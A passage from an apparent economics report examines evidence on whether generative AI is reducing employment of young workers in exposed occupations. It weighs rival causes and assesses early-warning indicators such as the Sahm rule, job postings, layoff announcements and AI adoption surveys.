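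In the sample, total employment grew by about 6 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

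The first version of the study, in August 2025, became famous for a decline of 13 percent. That figure was adjusted for events at each firm, so it is not comparable with the 19 percent. By the newer, simpler measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has widened by 4 percentage points since.

Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers' chance of leaving or losing their jobs has fallen at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly reacted, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the exposed, well-paid occupations.

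Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be small relative to national employment. The two most exposed fifths of occupations provided about 57 percent of this age group's jobs in 2022. If those jobs had grown by 10 percent instead of shrinking by 11 percent, the age group would have about 12 more jobs for every 100 it had then. But workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall over three and a half years is at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample.

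ADP's clients may also differ from the country as a whole. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percent in the payroll records but 2.2 percent in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a 5.5 percent gap to a 1.1 percent lead for the most exposed fifth, so the survey is consistent with no gap, but its difference from the payroll figure is too large to be sampling error. Part of the reason may be that roughly 30 percent of the payroll sample lacks job titles, which the economists fill in from the same worker's other records where they can.

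Government wage records give the study some support. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the economist Tucker found that hiring of young workers fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. But after adjustment, some of these trends may have begun before the release.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by how often people hand tasks to Claude. For each standard deviation increase in this automation score, employment fell about 10 percent among workers aged 22 to 25, about 4 percent among those aged 26 to 30, and little or not at all among older workers. Occupations in which people mostly work together with Claude showed no such decline, and their workers over 40 did slightly better than average. Higher interest rates would not obviously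 produce this pattern, but offshoring might, because tasks that are easy to hand to a model are often easy to hand to a contractor abroad.

### Rival causes

Several other changes affected the American labor market around the time of ChatGPT's release, and a simple correlation can't separate their effects from AI's. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies were reversing their 2021 hiring spree, and many offices had stayed partly remote after the pandemic. A St. Louis Fed study found that computing and mathematical jobs had both heavy AI use and rising unemployment (Fortune, 2025), but technology companies had also hired too many people for those jobs.

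Researchers typically adjust for each other possible cause and check whether the gap remains. The table shows Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results for workers aged 22 to 25 in a sample of firms that ADP has covered since 2018. The results compare the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Adjusted for | Gap, percentage points | 95 percent range |
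|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little AI exposure. But the measure of sensitivity comes from interest-rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so it could miss the effect of the 2022 increases on software firms and consultancies. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

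Over-hiring by technology companies does not explain the gap either. The gap is about the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. But the pandemic boom in exposed occupations went well beyond technology. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points by mid-2026, with around 13 of those points only reversing the earlier rise.

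The size of the decline therefore depends heavily on the starting date. An economist who started in mid-2020 would report a decline of 30 points, and one who started in 2018–2019 or November 2022 would report 17 or 18. Someone who thinks AI was too weak to replace anybody before mid-2025 would count only the decline since then, which is about 5 percent by the simpler measure.

If the decline in exposed occupations relative to others had only been a boom unwinding, it should have stopped around November 2022, when they returned to their pre-boom relative level. It continued for more than three years after that, which favors a lasting cause, whether or not that cause is AI.

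Iscenko and Millet (2026) have a different objection. They found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, at least six months before ChatGPT came out. They attribute the later fall in employment to a hiring freeze that had already begun, which reduced employment only as people left and were not replaced.

They also argue that looking at a narrow age group exaggerates the effect of a hiring freeze. Suppose a company employs 100 people aged 22 to 25, and every year 25 of them turn 26 while it hires 25 new graduates. If it cuts hiring by a fifth, it will have 95 young employees after one year and 80 after four, without laying anyone off. Its older workforce would barely change, since most of those people already have their jobs. A freeze caused by interest rates would therefore look just like one caused by AI, with the drop in employment concentrated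 among the young.

Young people in less exposed jobs also get older, so the comparison should cancel much of this effect, but not all of it. Exposed jobs more often require a degree and so depend more on hiring people aged 22 or older. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in occupations with few graduates, where this matters less. The objection shows that something other than AI probably started the slowdown, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why hiring of young people in these jobs was still so weak in 2026.

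Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young employees may learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, which would make employers prefer experienced people. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. The same adjustment weakens the link only slightly in the payroll records, even when the Stanford economists follow Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can, so the result seems to depend on the data.

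Education is the most serious problem. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so comparing the most and least exposed jobs largely means comparing graduates' work with everyone else's. If the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, the smaller, adjusted estimate is better. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

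More payroll data of the same kind would not settle whether AI caused the job losses. Separating occupations by how many of their workers have degrees helps a little. Among occupations with few graduates, employment of workers up to age 30 has fallen in those more exposed to AI and grown in those less exposed, and disrupted college courses can hardly explain that difference. Among occupations in which most workers have degrees, employment of young people has fallen with little relation to exposure, which suggests a problem that affects graduates in general.

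### Comparing firms

Some economists avoid relying on exposure scores by comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger did this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using résumés and job postings covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at the adopters had fallen by roughly 8 percent compared with other firms, while senior employment kept growing. The fall came mostly from hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing them, which matches the payroll records.

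Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached the opposite conclusion for Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, before and after chatbots arrived. They found no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time.

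The Danish data are better than any available in America because they link each person's AI use to changes in their pay. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI systems could do much less on their own. Tracking employed people also reveals little about graduates who were never hired. The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to, because experienced workers in the American payroll records have not suffered much either.

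Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also mislead. A firm that recruits an AI specialist may be reorganizing anyway, so changes in its workforce may have other causes. Competition can also make a net job loss look like a gain. Suppose two insurers start out the same size, and one adopts AI and wins customers from the other. If its workforce grows by 5 percent while its rival's shrinks by 15 percent, the comparison would show a gain of 20 percentage points from AI, even though the two companies together employ fewer people than before.

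### Unemployed workers and new graduates

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 look at unemployment instead of employment, and they seem to contradict each other. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a Cleveland Fed commentary, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

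The two studies differ in whom they count and which dates they compare, not in which survey they use. Fairlie and Wu use the household survey, and Kaymak almost certainly does too, since no other American source follows people of all occupations into and out of unemployment every month.

Kaymak found that people in occupations exposed to AI are taking longer to find new jobs, but are not losing their jobs faster. Longer searches alone can raise unemployment. If 1.5 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 35 percent of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at 1.5 / (1.5 + 35), or 4.1 percent. If the rate of job loss stays the same but only 28 percent of the unemployed find a job each month, unemployment settles at 5.1 percent.

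Like the mismatch index, a comparison by occupation leaves out graduates who have never worked. Fairlie and Wu study people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer enrolled, whether or not they have worked before. A rise in unemployment among laid-off bookkeepers would appear only in Kaymak's figures, while a shortage of first jobs would appear mainly in Fairlie and Wu's.

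Fairlie and Wu focus on June, July and August, when new graduates start looking for work and the group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Because the pandemic makes it hard to choose a normal year, they compare the summer of 2026 with the previous four. This is sensible if AI's effect arrived suddenly in 2026, but it understates the effect if it has been building up, because the earlier summers already contain part of it. For example, if AI added nothing to graduates' unemployment rate in 2022, 0.5 percentage points in 2023, 1 in 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2 in 2026, the average for the first four summers would be 0.75 points, and the comparison would show a rise of 1.25 points instead of 2.

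The household survey might not detect even that. If roughly four million people fit the definition, the survey reaches about 1,200 of them a month. Three months provide about 3,600 answers, but many come from the same people, so they may be equivalent to only 2,000 independent answers. If 8 percent are unemployed, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points for one summer and about 0.7 for the difference from the four earlier summers. The rise would have to reach 1.4 points to be statistically significant. An AI effect that had gradually built up to 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

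Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who want a job but are not actively looking. This makes the unemployment rate nearly two points higher, but they again found no significant increase. They also found no rise relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Young people without a degree are an imperfect benchmark, because a receptionist or call center worker among them may be as exposed to AI as a graduate. When Fairlie and Wu related unemployment in 2026 to both AI exposure and remote work, they found some evidence of a link with remote work.

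Their result rules out the sudden jump in graduate unemployment that some business leaders had predicted, but not a moderate rise. Kaymak's result is evidence of a real difference between occupations, but it doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because the period studied began just as interest rates were rising and technology companies were starting to cut back.

Other research from the Federal Reserve's regional banks also finds that people are struggling to get hired, but it disagrees about which people. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) reports larger declines in job finding among exposed workers, much as Kaymak does. Their companion piece for the Richmond Fed, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), attributes about half of the total decline since mid-2023 to less exposed workers. AI exposure is therefore important,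 but it can't be the only cause.

In January 2026, the Dallas Fed found that the employment share of young workers in highly exposed occupations had fallen from 16.4 to 15.5 percent. It attributed this mainly to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, as students do when they graduate with a job offer. Layoffs and slow job finding among the unemployed contributed little. This could help reconcile the other results, because a student who gets no offer and stays at university lowers employment without raising unemployment.

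California is a partial exception to the pattern of slow hiring and few layoffs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses the state's unemployment insurance claims, which come from people who have lost jobs. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, work by Hyman and others gives suggestive evidence of more layoffs there among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. California has unusually many technology companies, so it may be ahead of the rest of the country or may just be more affected by the end of the hiring boom.

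### A small effect or slow methods

Four years after ChatGPT's release, economists who have read the same studies still disagree about what they show. In September 2026, the Dallas Fed's *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026) concluded that AI had probably reduced demand for some positions. A month later, the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), reported "little consensus" on how adopting AI affects employment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* argues that it is premature to claim even that AI has harmed particular groups.

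The most official assessment is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a November review by Federal Reserve Board staff. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) call the labor market effects so far "small and somewhat mixed." They accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still to come. They completed most of the analysis in June, so the review is already several months behind the latest data.

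An estimate of total missing jobs would be more useful to the Fed, but it is even less certain. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a calculation by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would imply. The calculation assumes that trend would have continued through a pandemic and a sharp drop in labor force growth, which would have pushed employment below its old path even without AI. A more telling figure is the drop of about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The researchers name interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring as possible causes.

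The disagreement could mean that AI's effect is small, or that the methods are too slow to establish a larger one. At least for young workers, ruling out other causes is now a bigger obstacle than collecting data. The first version of the payroll study appeared 33 months after ChatGPT's release, while the comparable study of Chinese imports appeared nearly ten years after China joined the World Trade Organization. If the true national gap for young exposed workers is close to the 2 percent in the American Community Survey, both explanations are right, because an effect that small takes years to distinguish from zero.

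The survey's 2026 results should come out in autumn 2027 and would help show whether the job losses in the payroll sample are national. The margin of error reported for 2022 to 2024 implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the gap is still around 2 percent after two more years of rapidly growing AI use, the effect on employment has been small and the payroll sample is unrepresentative. If it has reached 10 percent, the losses are real and national, and economists who waited for the survey will have learned of them years late.

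A stronger economy would help show why young people in occupations exposed to AI can't find work. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, expects unemployment to keep falling into early 2027. If weak demand is the cause, these workers should catch up as the labor market tightens. If the gap keeps growing while other young workers find jobs easily, interest rates and past hiring mistakes will be hard to believe as causes, though remote work and poor schooling would still be possible explanations.

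The most decisive evidence would come from comparing firms that adopted AI at different times, which the Census Bureau could do by linking its survey of AI use to its wage records. If junior hiring drops in 2024 at firms that started using AI in 2024, and in 2026 at similar firms that started in 2026, no single event in 2022 can explain both drops. If junior hiring drops in neither group, and the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a loss of more than 1 or 2 percent, economists will have good reason to think that AI had little effect on hiring at those firms.

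## Signals that could move earlier

Linking those records could take years, so economists also follow faster, rougher figures, including leading indicators, which tend to change before the official figures do. To help detect job losses caused by AI, a leading indicator has to change well before the official job counts, cover the people AI is likely to affect, rarely give false alarms, and distinguish AI from other causes. Every candidate so far does not fully meet at least one of these requirements.

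False alarms are a bigger problem than their rate suggests, because lasting displacement is rare. Suppose it begins this year in 10 of 200 occupations. A signal that detects 90% of real cases would flag 9 of them. If it also flags 10% of the other 190 occupations, it would produce 19 false alarms. Only 9 of the 28 alarms, about a third, would be real.

### The Sahm rule

Economists have faced this problem for decades with recessions, and their best-known early warning is the Sahm rule. Sahm, in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed that the government automatically send people money when a recession begins, and she needed a trigger for the payments. Her indicator is:

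indicator = average unemployment rate over the last three months − lowest such average in the previous 12 months

The Sahm rule signals a recession when its indicator reaches 0.5 percentage points. Averaging three months of data smooths out random movements. Like the first-difference rule for interest rates, the Sahm rule doesn't depend on an estimate of the natural rate.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), the Sahm rule signaled all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month. It was also triggered shortly before two of them began, and once, in November 1976, without a recession. By comparison, the committee that officially dates recessions has taken an average of 6.3 months to announce that one has begun.

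A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms. The Wikipedia article *Sahm rule* gives these counts, which vary a little with the data and the rounding:

| Threshold | Recessions signaled before they began | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 4 | 5 or 6 |
| 0.4 points | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 points | 0 | 1 |

In July 2024 the three-month average unemployment rate was 4.13 percent, up from a low of 3.6 percent. This raised FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* to 0.53, which signaled a recession. Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, reports that Sahm was not concerned that the economy was in a recession at that moment. Days earlier she had told Fortune (2024) that immigration and the pandemic had changed the supply of labor in unusual ways, so the rule probably overstated the weakness. Newcomers who are looking for work raise the unemployment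 rate even if nobody loses a job. The Congressional Research Service found that people entering or reentering the labor force accounted for about a third of the rise in unemployment. No recession followed, and by February 2025 the indicator had fallen to 0.27.

In *Has the Recession Started?*, Michaillat and Saez (2024) tried to detect recessions faster by combining the Sahm indicator with a similar one for job vacancies and using whichever was lower. Because random blips rarely appear in both series at once, they could lower the threshold to 0.3 points without adding false alarms in the data from 1960 to 2022. Their rule detected recessions an average of 0.8 months after they began, compared with 2.1 months for the Sahm rule. For August 2024, it gave a 48 percent probability that a recession had started.

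*Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) examines why rules for detecting recessions fail by comparing 34 methods of choosing one. Each method chose using only data from before a certain date and was scored on how its choice performed afterwards. The seven methods that picked the rules with the earliest warnings in past data came last, mainly because those rules falsely signalled a recession during the slowdown of 2023 and 2024. Anyone who picks an indicator of AI job losses because it would have moved first in the past should expect false alarms too.

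The Sahm rule could also miss displacement altogether. The indicator captures at most about a year of a steady rise in unemployment, so the rate must rise by at least 0.5 points in a year to trigger it. In a labor force of 170 million, AI could add 800,000 people to the unemployed every year without triggering it. Faster losses would trigger it, but they would look like a recession.

### What AI can do

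AI can't replace workers until it can do their tasks, so its abilities are the earliest signal. According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a major technology usually gets better and cheaper first, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and employment change only after that.

One measure in the Federal Reserve note comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The note's data put this at 0.07 hours, or about four minutes, for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a doubling roughly every six months.

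The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

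The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, yet American unemployment fell over roughly the same period. A simple calculation shows why a rising score may have no effect for a while. Suppose a client pays a freelancer $500 for a project. Trying an AI agent instead costs $20, and checking its work costs $100. If the agent fails, the client still has to hire the freelancer. Trying the agent therefore saves money on average only if it succeeds more than 24 percent of the time (120/500). At a 2.5 percent success rate, the client loses an average of about $108 per project, and at 21 percent still loses $15. At 41.3 percent, the client saves about $87.

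Actual break-even points differ from job to job, and most are unknown. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than whole jobs, because someone has already specified the work in writing. An insurer, for example, would have to connect an AI system to its records and reorganize its claims department around it. Soto and colleagues point out that such adjustment costs are hard to observe. Any change predicted from capability scores can be attributed to AI, but the scores don't show when it will happen or how many jobs it will affect.

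### How much people use it

The Census Bureau's business survey is the most representative measure of AI use, and it comes out every two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest figure as 25.0 percent of American workplaces, up from about 17 percent in November 2025, when the bureau broadened the question. Another 28.2 percent of workplaces expect to use AI within six months. Firms have tended to guess too low, since actual use is 2.3 percentage points above what they predicted six months ago.

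The change in AI adoption over time within one survey is a better signal than the level, which depends heavily on who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2025 about 41 percent of people in one survey used generative AI for work, while 18 percent of firms in the Census survey used AI.

Even a firm that uses AI may use it very little. In an earlier round of the Census survey, 44 percent of the firms using AI said that it helped their workers do existing tasks, and only 10 percent used it to replace tasks, according to Goldschlag. Of the firms replacing tasks, 71 percent said that AI had replaced only a small number of them. In an international survey, about 90 percent of executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but only about 40 percent expected none over the next three. Executives are not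 especially good at forecasting, but their plans affect hiring before they affect the number of employees.

Spending records don't depend on how people interpret survey questions. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, found that 48 percent of its customers were paying for AI in February 2026, up from 26 percent in January 2025. A study of Ramp's records found that businesses that had relied on online freelancers spent less on them as they spent more on AI. This is about as close as any fast indicator comes to showing AI replacing paid work. However, Ramp's customers are not typical businesses, and freelancers do a small part of the country's work.

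AI companies' records show which tasks people hand over completely to AI, almost as soon as it happens. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues provides one piece of evidence that this measure tracks falling employment, since young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people handed tasks to Claude most often. But each company's records cover only its own customers. If a large insurer switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's records would show a surge in automated claims work even if the insurer was using no more AI than before.

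### Hiring

Job postings should change before employment does, because employers can cancel an advertisement in a day but may take years to shrink their workforce through departures. The recruitment site Indeed publishes weekly figures for postings. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, reports that postings in September were higher than a year earlier for the first time in almost four years.

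In the occupations most exposed to AI, job postings peaked in the spring of 2022, well before employment of young people in those jobs fell. Postings worked very well as an early warning of weaker hiring, but they did not show its cause. They began to fall before ChatGPT existed, so an economist who blamed AI for the first months of the decline would have been wrong.

The number of job postings can also differ from the number of openings. One advertisement may cover twenty openings, and a firm may leave another online to collect résumés. If AI makes advertisements easier to write, postings could rise while hiring falls.

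The entry-level share of postings could help tell AI from a general slowdown:

| Insurers' postings for claims handlers (invented) | All | Entry-level | Entry-level share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Recession | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| AI replaces junior work | 80 | 20 | 25% |

In the example, total postings fall more in the recession, but the entry-level share falls only when AI replaces junior work. In a real recession, the share can fall without AI, because employers with plenty of applicants can demand more experience. It could also fall if a company keeps hiring beginners but gives their jobs more senior titles. The share is more informative when the overall job market is improving, as it was in the autumn of 2026, because employers are then less able to demand extra experience.

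Data on actual hires are more reliable than job postings but arrive later. The job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who find work in a given month, captures longer searches like those the Cleveland Fed found in exposed occupations. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports a similar pattern, with searches taking about five weeks longer and workers aged 35 and over hit hardest. Tracking only graduates would miss those workers. Weak demand can also lower the job-finding rate, so a fall confirms that people are struggling to find work but doesn't show why.

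### Layoffs

New claims for unemployment benefits are the quickest official record of layoffs. They were below 200,000 for two weeks in a row in September 2026, which Berger considers really low. Claims are a good indicator of ordinary recessions, when many employers lay people off at once.

New unemployment claims would probably not reveal most AI displacement. If insurers laid off all 300,000 claims handlers over three years, and everyone applied for benefits, new unemployment claims would rise by about 1,900 a week, or 1 percent. Losing five million jobs over five years would add about 19,000 a week, which economists would notice. But if employers stopped hiring instead of laying people off, claims might not rise at all, because graduates who can't find a first job usually don't qualify for benefits.

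Continuing claims, the number of people still receiving unemployment benefits, are somewhat more useful because they rise when people who have lost their jobs search for longer. They resumed their decline in September. That is good news about laid-off workers, but claims can also fall because people's benefits have run out.

Employers file advance layoff notices before workers file unemployment claims. Federal law requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. New York requires 90 days and also asks whether automation was a reason. If employers answered honestly, the state would learn about an AI layoff three months before it happened. But employers risk bad publicity if they say yes, and the state can't easily disprove a denial. An insurer that cuts ten claims handlers at a time may never have to file a notice.

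### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts announced cuts in November 2026 at 75,321, up 71 percent from October. The number that employers blamed on AI has swung far more widely:

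| Month in 2026 | Cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | About 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI was 97 percent lower in October than in May, and in November it was sixteen times the October figure. The number of workers AI actually replaced can't have changed that much. Challenger counts planned cuts when companies announce them, although the jobs may take years to disappear, so announcements from a few large companies can move the monthly total this much. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut 20 to 30 percent of its product-supply staff by 2030 through automation, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

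The kinds of companies that cite AI for job cuts may be more informative than the total number of cuts. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that consumer products makers and insurers are now citing AI, "not just technology companies." Technology companies had their own reasons to cut staff after the 2021 hiring boom, which don't apply to a soap manufacturer. Even so, employers overall announced 41 percent fewer cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

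Economists at Goldman Sachs keep a separate count of AI-linked layoffs, which reached 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, objects that the bank has not shown how it counts them. That is about 5,000 layoffs a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an average month. Even if AI caused all 208,000, it would account for only about 0.3 percent of layoffs and dismissals over the period.

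The count of announced layoffs leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman Sachs used a model instead, and estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month after allowing for job gains. If that is right, the count misses more than half of the loss.

The reasons companies announce for job cuts are no more reliable than their answers to surveys, and even an honest reason can be ambiguous. Andy Challenger points out that firms may cut jobs to free up money for AI, whether or not AI can do the work. Workers cut for this reason have lost their jobs because of AI, but their employer may need to rehire if the investment disappoints.

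A useful check is whether a company names the work that AI will take over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that both Challenger's firm and the labor data company Lightcast say a plan should name this work. A year later, someone can verify a stated plan such as "AI will process simple windshield claims", but not a general claim such as "AI will make us more efficient".

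AI also creates jobs, which can hide losses in the national totals. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. Housing construction hid the loss of factory jobs in much the same way before 2007. A claims handler who loses their job can't easily become an electrician, and the construction work ends when the data centers are finished.

### Payroll processors

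Companies that run other firms' payrolls know almost at once how many people those firms employ. ADP publishes monthly and weekly estimates of private employment. With Stanford, it also maintains a dashboard that tracks workers by occupation and AI exposure, one of several in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*. This makes payroll records the best fast source of data on occupations. Job losses appear in them only after they happen, but months or years before they appear in comparable official data.

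ADP's total can mislead because its clients change. If a supermarket chain moves its payroll to another company, its workers vanish from the records without losing their jobs. The Stanford economists avoid this by following the same firms over time, but that excludes firms founded later. If AI helps new companies grow and hire many young people, the losses at established firms will look like losses for the whole country. Government surveys have so far shown a much smaller gap between young workers who are more and less exposed to AI than ADP's records do.

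An agency could correct for some of this by weighting ADP's clients to match the size and industry of all American firms. That would not help if ADP's clients differed from similar firms in other ways, such as their willingness to adopt new technology. A company that has outsourced its payroll may also be quicker to use AI for its paperwork.

### The labor share

The labor share is the part of the value of output that is paid to workers. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If AI did work that people used to do, the labor share would fall because more of the income would go to the owners of companies and computers.

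The change can be split into three parts:

growth in labor share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in prices − productivity growth

Over the past year, inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose 0.7 percent and productivity rose 2.4 percent. The labor share therefore fell about 1.7 percent, or just under one percentage point. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent.

AI could have contributed to the fall in the labor share, but so could anything else that raised profits faster than wages, such as price increases or workers' weak bargaining power. The labor share has been falling since long before generative AI existed. It also depends on the same figures as productivity, so it changes when they are revised. On December 8, the bureau cut its estimates of growth in labor cost per unit by 1.0 percentage point for the second quarter and 1.3 points for the third. If its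 price figures did not change, these revisions alone lowered the labor share by about 0.3 points.

Displacement can also leave the labor share unchanged. Suppose an insurer earns $120 million and pays its staff $60 million, a labor share of 50 percent. AI lets it cut the wage bill to $50 million, but competition forces it to lower premiums until it earns $100 million. Payroll has fallen by a sixth, but the labor share is still 50 percent. The measure is better for showing who gains from AI than for giving early warning of job losses.

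### Combining the signals

Economists could reduce false alarms by requiring two signals to agree, as Michaillat and Saez did with unemployment and vacancies. In the example of 200 occupations, if a second signal is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, requiring both would catch about 8 of the 10 real shifts and give about 2 false alarms. About 80 percent of the alarms would then be real, compared with a third for one signal. If half of each signal's false alarms came from the same cause, only 46 percent would be real.

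The two signals should therefore go wrong for different reasons. Job postings and hires are a poor pair, because higher interest rates reduce both. A better pair is the share of an occupation's tasks that people hand over to AI and the number of young people employers hire into it. Users switching between AI companies could distort the first, and a recession could distort the second, but neither would easily distort both. Payroll records and job-finding rates could then show whether the drop in hiring was leading to job losses. AI capability scores would help economists decide which occupations to watch next.

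In late 2026 this combination would probably raise an alarm for young workers in some exposed occupations, but not for the labor market as a whole. Goldman Sachs sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bank has also found effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services. But job postings have recovered slightly, and few people are claiming benefits. Soto and colleagues also judged in the summer that the economy was still building AI infrastructure, without broad displacement.

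Economists could test the combination on past shifts with Michaillat's method. They would first have to define displacement, because no committee dates it. They might count an occupation as displaced if it loses a fifth of its share of employment within five years and does not recover it in the next five. Real cases would include typists, travel agents, telephone operators and factory workers who competed with Chinese imports. The recessions of 2001 and 2008 would provide possible false alarms. The economists would set the thresholds on earlier cases and score the result on later ones, using only the data available at each date.

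They would need a substitute for AI use, such as firms' computer purchases for typists or import growth for furniture makers. Treating each occupation as a separate case would give them more examples than the 15 American recessions in Michaillat's data, but many occupations decline together, so the cases would not be independent. Detailed online postings also cover only recent decades. Hindsight is another problem. Michaillat acknowledges that he had seen the full history before he began, and anyone who picks travel agents for a test already knows what happened to them.

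Economists could test on future data whether a drop in hiring gives early warning of job losses caused by AI. They could publish a list now of the occupations where people are handing tasks to AI fastest, pair each with a similar occupation where they are not, and state in advance how large a difference in hiring would count as an alarm. Payroll records would give a first result within about a year. Repeating the test every six months would show how often the alarms were false and how long employers take to cut jobs after they stop hiring for them.

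## Adding up the delay in three cases

The detection lag depends mainly on how fast the jobs disappear and whether the people affected count as unemployed. Three cases cover most of the range:

1. In the sudden case, AI raises national unemployment by 2 percentage points in a year, or about 3.4 million people.
2. In the slow case, unemployment in the most exposed quarter of the labor force rises by a quarter of a point a year relative to everyone else. That is about 107,000 people a year.
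3. In the hiring freeze, employers stop recruiting beginners for exposed work but lay off few people.

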